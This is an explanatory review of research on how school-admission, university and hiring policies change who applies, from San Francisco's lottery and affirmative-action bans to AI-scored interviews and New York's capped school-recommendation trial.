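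Adopting a lottery can bring families into a district. Saltmarsh and Liu (2025), in *The Effect of Centralized-Admission School Lotteries on Between-School Segregation*, compared the 300 largest US school districts as some introduced centralised lotteries. White enrolment rose, and the average share of white students in a Black student's school increased by 1.6 percentage points. This small gain can occur simply because a district has more white students, even if it doesn't spread them more evenly among its schools.

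### San Francisco's lottery

San Francisco introduced a choice system for its public schools in 2011 to reduce segregation. Families could rank any number of schools anywhere in the city. Siblings of current students had first priority at elementary schools, followed by children from the areas with the lowest test scores. The district used a variant of top trading cycles, so in theory families had no reason to misreport their preferences.

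By 2018, the school board had found that segregation was worse than before the system began, and voted to replace the system. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) argue in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* that the designers wrongly assumed parents would know which schools they preferred, trust the procedure and rank schools honestly. The designers also expected children with priority to use it to get into the most popular schools.

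Robertson and colleagues compared these assumptions with the applications of 4,594 kindergartners in 2017.

| | Children from low-scoring areas | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of schools ranked | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Received their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Third graders meeting the English standard at the school they entered | 45% | 57% |

The first-choice figures, which make the priority look very effective, measure only whether families got what they asked for. Children from low-scoring areas still enrolled in schools with weaker results. A higher priority leaves two obstacles in place. Some parents could not manage the journey to a distant school, and the district's African American parents' council had warned that Black students faced racism in diverse classrooms.

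The priority was still useful. In the schools that children with priority attended, 45 percent of third graders met the English standard, compared with 32 percent in the average school in the low-scoring areas. About three-quarters of these children enrolled outside those areas.

The reason their lists were shorter is less clear. Parents with less time may have researched fewer schools, but a family with a 96 percent chance of getting its first choice also has little need for a long list. White families, who ranked 16.5 schools on average, may have been trying to improve their chances or protect themselves against a bad result.

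Robertson and colleagues also interviewed 13 parents, none of whom felt they clearly understood the algorithm. One had heard that parents should list as many schools as possible, but also that listing only two would improve the odds. The parents had volunteered through online groups. Few were from low-income families, and none of the 12 who gave their race was Black. The interviews are therefore better evidence of educated parents' confusion about the system than of disadvantaged families' reasons for choosing particular schools.

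The study also does not estimate how segregated the schools would have been without the lottery. Segregation increased after 2011, so the system did not achieve its main aim, but changes in the city's population could have contributed to the increase.

### The plan to bring back neighbourhood schools

San Francisco has taken a long time to replace the lottery. In December 2020, the board approved a system in which families would choose among several schools in their own zone. *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District* (Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2021) gave the starting date as 2023–24. A later paper, *Optimization Meets Participation* (Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo), gave it as 2026–27.

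On 13 October 2026, San Francisco's school board changed direction and voted 5–2 for a neighbourhood system. *SFUSD board backs neighborhood schools, ending elementary school lottery* (Boehm, 2026) reports that families could still apply to some schools with special programmes, such as language immersion. The plan had less support from parents than an alternative that preserved more choice, according to *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* (Maxwell, 2026).

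The policy is not yet final. In a statement reproduced in *School choice in San Francisco* by the economist Alvin Roth (2026), the district says the vote "sets a direction". Officials will consult families about the details before a final vote on 13 April 2027. The new system would begin with students who enrol in 2028–29 and would guarantee every family a place near home, however late they apply.

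Research on the zone plan appeared just after the vote. Irene Lo and colleagues, who had worked with the district since 2019, estimated families' preferences from past applications and simulated several policies, none of which was best on every measure. In the abstract that Roth reproduces, they report that zones with reserved seats would put fewer minority students in high-poverty schools and keep children close to home, but would reduce choice. City-wide choice with reserves and a priority for nearby families could reduce segregation further, but would make assignments less predictable.

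If nobody moved house, a neighbourhood guarantee could send many children from low-scoring areas back to schools with weaker results. But the guarantee would also give families a new reason to move, as Seattle's return to neighbourhood schools did in 2010. Han and Idoux estimate that moving roughly halved the total welfare loss from Seattle's change. In a January 2025 version of the study, they also found that cheaper housing fully compensated low-income renters for having less choice, and that the policy did not increase racial segregation or lower the quality of the schools low-income children attended.

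One reason may be that disadvantaged families were already making less use of choice. Han, Idoux and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Enrollment in Seattle* that better-off families were more willing to choose a school outside their neighbourhood and tended to pick whiter, higher-performing ones. In San Francisco, by contrast, most children with priority left their area for kindergarten, so they have more to lose. The Seattle results also depend on a model of the housing market, and rents in San Francisco may respond differently.

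### A shorter list in Barbados

Families can also react to changes in the application form. In Barbados, students enter secondary school on the basis of a single exam, and parents must submit a list of schools before they know the score. The government lowered an existing limit on the number of schools each list could include. *Constrained School Choice and the Demand for Effective Schools* (Beuermann and Pariguana, 2026) studies the effects using records from 1987 to 2011.

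When they had fewer choices, many parents stopped listing the most selective schools instead of just deleting their last choices. Suppose a family prefers schools A, B, C and D in that order, but its child has almost no chance at A. With four choices, the family can list A without leaving out any of the others, but with three, it will probably list B, C and D.

Assignments hardly changed, because most of the omitted schools would have rejected the child anyway. But a child who does unexpectedly well can miss out on a place at a school their parents omitted. Fewer than 10 percent of students who scored high enough for a selective school had parents who had not applied to one.

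The shorter lists also make applications a misleading guide to what parents want. A researcher who assumed that the family in the example had listed its three favourite schools would conclude that it liked D better than A. Beuermann and Pariguana show how much this can matter by analysing the same data in two ways:

- If they assumed that parents listed their favourite schools, they found no evidence that parents cared about a school's effect on exam results and wages, once they accounted for the ability of its students.
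- If they assumed instead that each student ended up at the school their parents liked best among those that would have admitted them, parents seemed to value both.

The answers differ because the most selective schools were also the most effective. Families who left these schools out of their applications may have thought admission was impossible, but their choices made them seem not to care about effectiveness. The small change in assignments supports the second method but can't prove it, because some parents misjudged their children's chances.

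When the government shortened the lists, it also restricted lower-ranked choices by area, which makes the effect of the shorter lists harder to isolate. Beuermann and Pariguana therefore also looked separately at first and second choices, which the geographic rules didn't affect.

In New York, too, Idoux (2021) found that estimates of families' preferences changed substantially once the model allowed for families ranking schools strategically. A district that treats old lists as fixed preferences can therefore mispredict a reform's effects even if families' real preferences don't change.

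A tighter limit can also distort fairness statistics. Suppose 400 students apply for 100 seats at a selective school, and 200 of them have no chance. If those 200 stop applying, the admission rate doubles from 25 to 50 percent, even though the school admits the same students. If most of the students who stop applying come from one group, that group's rate will rise the most, and the school will appear to have become fairer to that group.

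### Tests and context in university admissions

Universities depend on students' decisions both when students apply and when they accept or decline an offer. Klasik (2025), in *College Admissions*, reviews evidence that a change at one stage may have little effect at the next. When some US colleges give admissions officers extra information about each applicant's high school and neighbourhood, the officers admit more students from poorly resourced backgrounds, but their enrolment stays largely the same. An offer may not help a student who can't afford to accept it or who prefers another college.

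The first colleges to make admission tests optional received many more applications, but at first the make-up of their student body changed little. Over a longer period, test-optional colleges enrolled more women, racial minorities and students from lower-income families. Because these gains came after the rise in applications, neither application numbers nor the first year's enrolment would have been a reliable measure of the policies' success.

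### California's ban on affirmative action

California voters banned racial preferences at public universities in 1996, and the University of California first admitted undergraduates under the ban in 1998. Admission rates for Black and Hispanic students fell sharply at the most selective campuses. Economists disagree about how many students also stopped applying.

*Would the Elimination of Affirmative Action Affect Highly Qualified Minority Applicants?* (David Card and Alan Krueger, 2005) compares where students sent their SAT scores before and after California and Texas ended race-conscious admissions, using these records as a substitute for application data. Highly qualified Black and Hispanic students were as likely as before to send their scores to selective state universities.

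These students could expect to get in without a preference, so their chances had changed little. The finding is evidence against the fear that the ban would drive them away by making campuses seem unwelcoming. It provides much less evidence about students whose admission had depended on affirmative action.

Kate Antonovics and Ben Backes (2013) studied a wider range of students in *Were Minority Students Discouraged from Applying to University of California Campuses after the Affirmative Action Ban?* They found a small relative fall in score-sending by underrepresented minority students, concentrated at Berkeley and UCLA among the students whose chances of admission had fallen most. Some students seem to have switched to less selective campuses instead of giving up on the university.

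In *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, Zachary Bleemer (2022) used University of California application records to show that the ban on affirmative action deterred thousands of qualified minority students from applying to any of the university's campuses. Those who did apply tended to end up at less selective colleges and later earned about 5 percent less per year than they otherwise would have.

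The three findings conflict less than they seem to. Card and Krueger studied the students with the least reason to react. Students can also send a score without applying, so score sending is an imperfect measure of applications. And a small percentage can still be a large number of people. If 20,000 minority students are eligible each year and the share who apply falls by 5 percentage points, the university loses 1,000 applicants a year.

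Bleemer's application records are the better evidence on how many people applied, but researchers cannot observe what minority students would have done without the ban. Estimating the ban's effect by comparing them with other students requires assuming that applications from both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. The university also expanded its outreach after the ban, which could have hidden part of the deterrent effect.

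### Texas and the top tenth

When Texas universities had to stop considering race in admissions, the state guaranteed places to the top tenth of each high school class. If students had stayed where they were, those places would have gone to the best students at every school, including schools that had rarely sent anyone to the leading universities. But the guarantee gave some students a reason to switch schools.

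Suppose a student would rank 30th out of 200 at a competitive high school and 8th out of 100 at the local one. Only the local school would give the student a guaranteed university place. If the student goes there, whoever would have ranked 10th drops to 11th and loses the guarantee.

Cullen, Long and Reback measured this switching by comparing students' moves between eighth and tenth grade before and after the plan began. Many of the students who switched chose their neighbourhood school over a more competitive magnet school. They displaced minority students from the top tenth, which slightly weakened the plan's effect on university diversity.

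Few students could gain by switching, so even a high rate of switching among them had only a modest overall effect. The comparison over time can't show each family's reasons, but a general shift towards neighbourhood schools would not explain why the change was concentrated among students who stood to benefit.

The same response can weaken a percentage plan's effect on universities, but it could also make high schools less segregated if high-achieving students stay at schools they would otherwise have left. Klasik concludes that percentage plans still produce less racially diverse university classes than race-conscious admissions did, because a student's high school only roughly indicates their race.

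### Applications after the 2023 ruling

In June 2023, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at almost all colleges, public and private. Despite fears that minority students would stop applying, the racial make-up of applicants using the Common App, an online form that more than 1,000 colleges accept, changed little in the first year.

Enrolment changed much more at some universities. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Black students made up 5 percent of the class that entered in 2024, compared with about 13 percent in previous years. At Harvard, their share fell from 18 percent in 2023 to 14 percent in 2024 and about 12 percent in 2025. At Yale, it stayed at 14 percent in 2024.

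If the applicant pool was stable, admission decisions probably caused most of the fall at the first two universities. But the national total can stay the same while students change which colleges they apply to, as some did in California. Enrolment figures also depend on both who receives offers and who accepts them, and most universities do not publish offers by race. More applicants may have chosen not to state their race once it could no longer help them, and problems with a new federal financial aid form disrupted the 2024 admissions round.

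## Do quotas and automated screening change who applies for a job?

Experiments show that quotas and automated screening can both change who applies for a job, but similar policies have had different effects in different settings. In hiring, researchers can often assign people to different rules at random and see who goes on to apply. Admission reforms usually affect a whole district or state at once, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them.

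### A quota in a laboratory tournament

A quota for women seems likely to lower the quality of hires if few strong women have applied. Niederle, Segal and Vesterlund (2013), in *How Costly Is Diversity?*, tested whether announcing a quota changes who competes. They recruited 42 women and 42 men at Harvard Business School and put them in groups of three women and three men. Participants had five minutes to add up as many sets of five two-digit numbers as they could. They did this once for 50 cents per correct answer, and once in a tournament that paid the top two in each group $1.50 per correct answer and the other four nothing.

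Participants then chose between the two payment schemes for another round. Because the tournament paid winners three times as much, it offered higher expected earnings to anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of winning. Later they chose again under a quota that made the best-performing woman one winner and the best performer among the remaining five people the other.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
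| Would expect to earn more by competing, no quota | 29% | 50% |
| Chose to compete, no quota | 31% | 74% |
| Would expect to earn more by competing, quota | 40% | 38% |
| Chose to compete, quota | 83% | 45% |

Without a quota, among people who had solved at least 14 problems, enough to make the tournament the better bet, every man entered but only a third of the women did. With the quota, all the women in this group entered.

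This made the quota much easier to meet than it would have been with the original entrants. Suppose an employer wants to hire everyone who enters and solves at least 15 problems, and wants half of its hires to be women. Without a quota, 23 entrants met that standard, but only six were women. To meet the quota from these entrants, the employer would have to hire only 12 people, or lower the standard to 10 problems to hire 23. When participants knew about the quota before choosing whether to enter, 22 entrants met the original standard and half of them were women, so the employer could hire them all. The first calculation applies the quota to D(f<sub>0</sub>), and the second applies it to D(f).

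Better odds explain only part of women's response. In the mixed groups, 30 of the 42 men guessed that they would finish in the top two, but neither men nor women were overconfident about their rank within their own sex. The quota made women compete mainly against other women, which narrowed the confidence gap between men and women. Women also seemed more willing to compete when the rules mentioned affirmative action, even when competing only meant submitting an old score.

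Niederle and colleagues say they did not set out to measure the drawbacks of a real quota. Participants competed against their group's earlier scores, so extra entrants didn't reduce anyone's chance of winning. In a real competition, extra entrants would reduce other people's chances, and some of the many women who entered although they were unlikely to win might be discouraged from applying again. The experiment does show that an employer should announce a quota before people decide whether to apply.

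HR Dive reports research in which applicants seemed to prefer measurable diversity goals, such as hiring 50 percent women. Employers may not be free to set such goals, though. HR Dive also reports that two US government agencies, in their guidance, call it unlawful to use quotas to balance a workforce by race or sex.

### The wording of job advertisements

Many US employers instead state in their job advertisements that they offer equal employment opportunity. Leibbrandt and List (2025), in *Do equal employment opportunity statements encourage racial minorities?*, varied whether advertisements in ten US cities included such a statement. Among more than 2,000 job seekers, the statement did not make racial minorities more willing to apply, and in some cities it discouraged them. In a 2018 version of the paper, they claimed that the statement discouraged minority applicants overall. The experiment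 did not measure who was hired.

In the application model described earlier, the statement would help only if it raised people's estimate of their chances or made the job more attractive. Job seekers may have seen it too often to learn anything from it. Other messages can work better. Flory, Leibbrandt and colleagues, in *Leader signals and “growth mindset”*, changed a small part of the recruiting materials that a Fortune 500 company sent to 5,000 prospective applicants. Some of the changes strongly affected the racial gap in who went on to apply.

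Stating a preferred sex in a job advertisement can discourage applicants, and removing these statements had a large effect on applications in China. Until 2019, employers using a job board in the city of Xiamen could select a preferred sex for each vacancy. About 12 percent of advertisements asked for women and a similar share asked for men. On 1 March 2019, the board removed this field from every advertisement without warning employers or job seekers. Kuhn and Shen (2023), in *What Happens When Employers Can No Longer Discriminate in Job Ads?*, compared applications to the same advertisements before and after the change. Their main sample contained about 117,000 advertisements and 3.1 million applications.

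Once jobs were open to everyone, many more people applied for those that had asked for the other sex, and employers treated these applicants surprisingly well. Women's share of callbacks for jobs that had asked for men rose by 61 percent, from a base of about 5 percent. Men's share of callbacks for jobs that had asked for women rose by 146 percent, from a base of about 7 percent. The difference arose partly because women applied less to jobs that had asked for women, while men kept applying as before to jobs that had asked for men. The change therefore expanded men's access more than women's.

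The change mostly affected lower-wage jobs and did little to integrate occupations such as nursing, driving and electrical work. Kuhn and Shen had no data on whom employers hired, but they note that David Card and colleagues, who did, found that Austria's 2004 ban on such requests also made workplaces more integrated. In Xiamen, employers had written their advertisements without expecting the change. With more warning, some might have hinted at a preferred sex in the job description instead.

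### Who sees the advertisement

People can't respond to a job advertisement they never see. On a social media site, an employer chooses a target audience and a budget, and the platform's software selects which members of that audience see the advertisement. It usually selects people who are cheap to reach or likely to click.

Suppose an employer pays to show a job advertisement 1,000 times to an audience of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. If the platform predicts that 3 percent of the men and 2 percent of the women will click, it gets the most clicks by showing the advertisement only to men. No women apply, even though the employer targeted both sexes and the predicted difference was one percentage point. The employer could conclude from its records that women were not interested.

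Advertising prices can have the same effect. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found in 2019 that an advertisement for careers in science and technology reached fewer women than men, although the advertiser intended it to be gender-neutral. Other advertisers were willing to pay more for young women's attention, so reaching them cost more.

A skewed audience does not prove discrimination, because more men than women may be qualified for a particular job. In a 2021 audit, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann therefore compared advertisements for pairs of jobs that needed similar qualifications but employed different proportions of men and women. One pair was delivery jobs at Domino's, where most drivers were men, and Instacart, where more were women. Facebook showed the Instacart advertisement to relatively more women, a difference that qualifications could not explain.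 The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements discriminated by sex, following tests by the campaign group Global Witness. Such tests measure who sees an advertisement, but not how many of the people who didn't see it would have applied or got the job.

### Applications written with AI

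Writing a good application used to take time, which discouraged people who had little interest in the job or little chance of getting it. The letters also gave employers information, because stronger candidates tended to write better ones. AI tools reduce the time it takes to apply and make the letters more alike.

Suppose 30 of 100 applicants are strong. Without AI, 80 percent of the strong applicants and 20 percent of the others send a well-tailored letter. With AI, 90 percent of the strong applicants and 80 percent of the others do.

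| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants with a tailored letter | 24 | 27 |
| Other applicants with a tailored letter | 14 | 56 |
| Share of tailored letters from strong applicants | 63% | 33% |

With AI, an employer learns almost nothing from a tailored letter, because the share of strong applicants among those who send one is close to the 30 percent among all applicants. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert found evidence of this on Freelancer.com in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). Employers were willing to pay more for workers who sent tailored applications before language models became available, but not afterwards. In a simulation where written applications carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

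Help with writing can also correct a misleading signal. In an earlier experiment with nearly half a million job seekers, Emma van Inwegen and colleagues found that people were 8 percent more likely to be hired when software improved the writing in their CVs, with no sign that employers were less satisfied. Fixing errors may help employers recognize someone who writes badly but would do the job well, while generating a whole letter can hide differences that matter. Employers that can no longer rely on letters are likely to look for other evidence, such as interviews conducted or assessed by software.

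### When AI assesses the answers

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, advertised a real web developer job in the United States and invited all 726 applicants to answer five written interview questions. They told some applicants that AI would assess the answers and others that a hiring team would.

| | Hiring team | AI |
|---|---|---|
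| Women who completed the application | 52% | 69% |
| Men who completed the application | 60% | 48% |
| Women's share of completed applications | 22% | 29% |

The effects on women's and men's completion rates are both statistically significant, but the change in women's share of the final pool is not (p = 0.11). In a separate survey of technology workers, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from human evaluators than from AI, which may explain why more women completed the application.

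A second experiment studied the people who evaluate applicants. The economists asked 507 technology workers to rate four applicants each and told them the ratings would help decide who went forward. Without AI scores, evaluators gave men an average of 74.5 points out of 100 and women 71.6. The gap disappeared when the economists hid applicants' names. It fell to about one point when evaluators saw names along with scores from the AI tool, which rated men and women about equally.

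The average gaps are small, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The effect was clearer among the highest ratings, which matter most for hiring. At the 90th percentile, after adjusting for applicants' backgrounds, women's ratings were 3.0 points below men's without the AI scores and 4.6 points above with them. Combining both experiments, Avery and colleagues estimate that AI more than doubled women's share of the top tenth of applicants. These results are based on ratings, not on the hires that followed.

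In a larger experiment, reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) did not find the same effect on applications. They advertised three technology jobs and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to record answers to interview questions without an interviewer present, and again told some that AI would assess them and others that people would. The completion rate was 3 percentage points lower among those told that AI would assess them, a difference that chance could explain, and no version of the recorded interview particularly suited men or women.

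The recording itself mattered much more. In a comparison group that only had to confirm its interest, 85 percent of applicants continued, compared with 68 percent of those asked to do a live online interview and 40 percent of those asked to record one. Men and women were about equally likely to confirm their interest, but women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. Recorded interviews also deterred well-qualified people. Among applicants with a degree, 41 percent completed a recorded interview, while 87 percent of those in the comparison group continued.

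To find out why, the economists asked 606 people with suitable skills to imagine receiving an invitation. Those who imagined being invited to a recorded interview thought the employer had invited 35 percent of applicants, compared with 21 percent for a live interview. They also rated the process less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8. Both beliefs predicted a lower stated chance of completing the interview.

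The two experiments may have produced different results about AI because applicants faced different alternatives. In the first, applicants typed their answers, so the main difference was who or what assessed them. In the second, many may have disliked recording themselves so much that the assessor made little difference. The first experiment also ended in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the second began in 2024, so applicants may have had different ideas about AI. The first included only about 170 women, which makes its estimates less certain.

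The 2026 experiment also compared how AI and professional recruiters scored the same recorded answers. Men made up 48 percent of the AI's top quarter of candidates and 63 percent of the recruiters'. Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented candidates made up 37 percent of the AI's top quarter and 30 percent of the recruiters'. An employer could therefore lose women by requiring recorded answers and offset part of that loss by using AI to score the answers.

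The AI scores also predicted better than the recruiters' scores whether candidates would find a new job or role. Candidates with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have one a year later, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' scores. But this doesn't measure how well people would have done the advertised jobs. More than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform, so some candidates may have found work partly because other employers relied on similar scores.

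### When AI conducts the interview

An AI interviewer can hold a conversation as well as record answers. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs. The jobs were in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to an AI voice interviewer, a human interviewer, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

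Applicants interviewed by AI were 12 percent more likely to receive a job offer, 18 percent more likely to start a job, and 17 percent more likely to still be in it after 30 days. The people hired were no less productive. Jabarian and Henkel link these results to more consistent interviews, which gave recruiters more useful information.

The trial compared applicants for the same 48 vacancies. If recruiters had limited places, some of the AI group's extra offers may have otherwise gone to people with human interviewers, so the gain could be smaller if everyone had an AI interview. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7 percent of AI interviews, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review them.

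When applicants had a choice, 78 percent chose the AI interviewer, and those with lower test scores were more likely to do so. If recruiters learned of this pattern, they might hold that choice against an applicant, which would give strong candidates a reason to avoid the AI interviewer.

According to the trial's registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025), these applicants had already applied and passed an initial screening. The trial therefore can't show whether announcing an AI interview in the advertisement would attract people or put them off. Suppose 1,000 people pass the screening and 100 of them receive offers after human interviews. With AI interviews, 112 would receive offers. But if announcing the AI interview reduced the number of similar applicants by more than about 11 percent, the employer would make fewer offers than with human interviews.

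### From one employer to a whole market

Even a reliable experiment at one employer may not predict what happens when other employers adopt the same practice. In *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) randomly assigned gender-neutral wording to advertisements on a Spanish-language technology job platform. The neutral wording attracted more women. The researchers also examined whether it affected other advertisements.

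Suppose two employers each receive applications from 30 women. One adopts neutral wording, and ten women apply there instead of to the other employer. The total is still 60, but the first employer now has 40 female applicants and the second has 20, so comparing the two makes the wording appear to attract 20 more women. If the second employer adopts the same wording, each may go back to 30.

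## Can recommendations correct unequal applications?

Some students never apply to good schools that would have accepted them, which researchers call undermatching. Chiang and colleagues report that Kenny Peng and colleagues (2026) found undermatching was more common among Black, Hispanic and low-income students in New York. If these students had listed other programmes, they could have entered ones that were at least as close to home and were more selective or had better results. The gaps were largest among students with the strongest applications.

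Deferred acceptance can't prevent undermatching. It rules out justified envy only at schools that students list, so a student's high priority at a school they left out has no effect. A district could try to fix this by advising students on which schools to list, without changing its admission rules.

Chiang and colleagues identified 240 New York middle schools that sent fewer than 15 percent of their students to high-performing high schools. They defined high performance by graduation rates, readiness for college and careers, and safety. These middle schools taught about a third of the city's future high school students but supplied only 11.5 percent of the students at high-performing schools. Yet more than half of the students at these middle schools were almost certain to get an offer from at least one high-performing programme within 45 minutes of home if they applied.

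### Missing information or different preferences

A student may leave out a programme because they have never heard of it, because they underestimate their chances, or because they prefer another one. Recommendations can help in the first two cases. Peng and colleagues judged programmes by measures such as selectivity and academic results, so some of the undermatching they found may reflect students' preferences.

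Lee and Son (2023), in *Distributional Impacts of Centralized School Choice*, tried to separate students' awareness of schools from their preferences. New York's school directory listed schools alphabetically, and students were much less likely to apply to those on later pages. Alphabetical order shouldn't affect how much a student would like a school, so many families had probably not considered the schools on those pages. The pattern was stronger among Black and Hispanic students.

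Lee and Son then built a model in which each student considers only some of the city's 763 programmes. They estimate that about 28 percent of students get one of their five favourites, compared with 3 percent if everyone went to a neighbourhood school. The 28 percent would roughly double if students considered every programme, and Black and Hispanic students would gain the most. Recommending 30 programmes to each student would recover between 20 and 36 percent of the welfare lost because students are unaware of some programmes.

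Information can also lead students to aim lower. Naviance, a college-planning tool used in US high schools, shows students how earlier applicants from their school fared. Mulhern found that in one district it increased attendance at four-year colleges, especially among lower-income students, but deterred applications to selective colleges where admission looked unlikely. The colleges a student sees also depend on where earlier students from the same school applied, so if nobody applies to a college one year, students can be less likely to apply there the next.

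### When everyone follows the same advice

Suppose a programme has 20 seats and usually gets 12 applicants. Everyone has the same priority, so a lottery decides who gets in if more than 20 apply. The district recommends the programme to 60 other students and tells them that they are almost sure to get in. This is true for any one of them if the other 59 don't apply.

| Share of the 60 who follow the advice | Total applicants | Chance of a place |
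|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 100% |
| 20% | 24 | 83% |
| 50% | 42 | 48% |
| All | 72 | 28% |

The district's prediction was correct at first, but the recommendation made it wrong. Under deferred acceptance, a rejected student moves on to their next choice, so adding a programme does little harm if the rest of the list stays the same. It can do great harm if the student drops a safer choice to make room. Once the programme is full, each newcomer admitted takes a seat that someone else would have had.

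Peng and colleagues simulated recommendations for students in New York. For each student, they found changes to the student's list that would have led to a better programme if nobody else had changed theirs. When many students made these changes at once, many ended up with no match.

Chiang and colleagues ran a similar test on applications from 2024–25, recommending 56 high-performing programmes to every eligible student. New York tells applicants that a "high" chance of an offer means at least 99 percent. The acceptance rate for applicants with a "high" chance fell below 80 percent at 7 of the 56 programmes if 20 percent of students followed a recommendation, and at 15 if half did.

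The advice was least reliable for students with the fewest options. Where only one good programme is nearby, the district recommends it to everyone in the area. When 20 percent followed the advice, 52 percent of students eligible for only one programme got into the one they had added, compared with 91 percent of those eligible for five or more. Giving every student at a middle school the same list worked even worse, because most programmes then rejected more than half their applicants.

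### Limiting the recommendations

Chiang and colleagues designed a method that limits how many students hear about each programme. It has four steps.

1. Define the desirable matches. In New York, these paired students from the low-sending middle schools with high-performing programmes within 45 minutes of home where they had a high chance of an offer. The programme also had to be one that few students from their middle school already attended.
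2. Simulate the match. Take the previous year's lists, assume that a fixed share of students put one recommended programme at the top, and run deferred acceptance again.
3. Cap the recommendations for each programme. Start by allowing all of them, then lower the caps until the acceptance rate for applicants with a high chance stays above a chosen floor.
4. Allocate the recommendations to the new year's applicants within those caps.

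In the example with 20 seats, a floor of 95 percent allows 21 applicants, nine more than usual. The district can recommend the programme to 22 of the 60 students if it expects 40 percent to follow its advice, or to 45 if it expects 20 percent.

If k<sub>i</sub> is the number of recommendations that student i receives, the last step chooses the allocation that maximises

Σ<sub>i</sub> √k<sub>i</sub>.

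A student's first recommendation adds 1 to this total and the second adds only 0.41, so the method reaches as many students as possible before giving anyone a second. Suppose the district can recommend programmes X and Y once each. Student P is eligible for both, and student Q only for X. Giving P both recommendations scores 1.41, while giving Y to P and X to Q scores 2. A method that only counted recommendations would rate the two allocations equally.

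Chiang and colleagues prove that, with a floor of 95 percent, this method produces at least 95 percent of the desirable matches that any allocation within safe caps could be expected to produce. The proof assumes that students respond as the model predicts and that raising one programme's cap never makes another programme more crowded. The second assumption can fail because a student who loses a place at one programme moves on to another.

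The table shows the simulated results for 2024–25, with a floor of 80 percent and 20 percent of students following the advice.

| | No caps | Caps only | Caps and balanced allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 26,325 | 16,175 | 16,175 |
| Students who receive any | 11,417 | 7,838 | 9,804 |
| Acceptance rate at recommended programmes | 70% | 98% | 89% |
| Students matched to a recommended programme | 1,597 | 1,520 | 1,744 |

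The balanced allocation sent out far fewer recommendations than the version without caps but produced more matches. It also helped students in places with little choice. Bronx Latin was the only school in the Bronx with an eligible programme, and 630 students lived in areas where it was the only programme anyone was eligible for. With caps alone, 9 of these students matched there, compared with 25 under the balanced allocation, which is still only 4 percent of them.

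The caps also raise a fairness problem. In this simulation, about 1,600 eligible students received no recommendation, although some were probably very similar to students who received one. The district could draw lots among similar students to give them equal chances of a recommendation.

### The 2025–26 trial

Chiang and colleagues tested the method with New York City Public Schools in the 2025–26 admissions round. The district insisted that a "high" chance remain accurate, because families might otherwise stop trusting its predictions. The researchers therefore set the caps to keep acceptance at 95 percent even if 40 percent of students followed the advice. They also used only 15 programmes, none of them in the Bronx or Staten Island.

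The researchers randomly assigned middle schools so that all, half or none of the eligible students at each school received recommendations. The district emailed parents a list of nearby high-performing programmes where their child had a high chance of an offer. All applicants could already look up this information, so the trial tested the effect of drawing attention to it. For a fair comparison, the researchers also worked out which programmes the method would have recommended to control students.

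| | Received recommendations | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 444 | 822 | – |
| Ranked a recommended programme | 16.4% | 10.5% | 0.011 |
| Matched to a recommended programme | 5.6% | 3.3% | 0.071 |

The emails clearly changed where students applied, but their effect on where students matched is uncertain. In the treated group, 25 students matched to a recommended programme, about ten more than expected at the control group's rate. After adjusting for borough and school size, the estimated gain is 2.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6. The true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to nearly 6 points, and the upper end would almost triple the control group's rate.

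This result justifies a larger trial but doesn't establish that the emails got more students into these programmes. The researchers had named matching as a main outcome in advance, so they did not pick it out after seeing the data. But *Nudges for high school applications* (Chiang and Garg, 2025), the trial's registration, reports a statistical power calculation only for applications. It estimated that the trial could reliably detect an increase of about 7 points, which is much larger than any likely change in matches.

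No treated student was rejected by a recommended programme, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the caps work. Only 25 treated students were considered for one, because the others who ranked one had already got into a programme they ranked higher. If these programmes accepted only 90 percent of such applicants, there would still be a 7 percent chance of seeing no rejections among 25. With so few students involved, the programmes might not have become crowded even without caps. The simulation is therefore still the best evidence for the caps.

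A survey suggests why more students did not follow the advice. Only 42 treated families replied, of whom 25 had read an email and 11 said it affected their decisions. The most common reason for leaving out a recommended programme was that its subject area didn't match the student's interests. Recommendations that took those interests into account might be more useful and spread applicants across more programmes.

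### What an extra match is worth

Even a confirmed increase in matches would not prove that students were better off. A school can have a high graduation rate because it admits students who were likely to graduate anyway. *Allocating Students to Schools* describes research which found that attending a school outside the neighbourhood in New York reduced on-time graduation and college enrolment. The researchers attributed this to longer journeys and schools that were little better than those nearby. The emails recommended programmes up to 45 minutes away, so a longer journey could offset some of the benefit.

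An extra match can also take a place from another student. More than half of the recommended programmes had more applicants than seats the year before. The caps protect applicants who have a high chance of an offer, but they allow the newcomers to displace applicants with lower chances. The effect on inequality depends partly on who the displaced applicants are and where they go instead.

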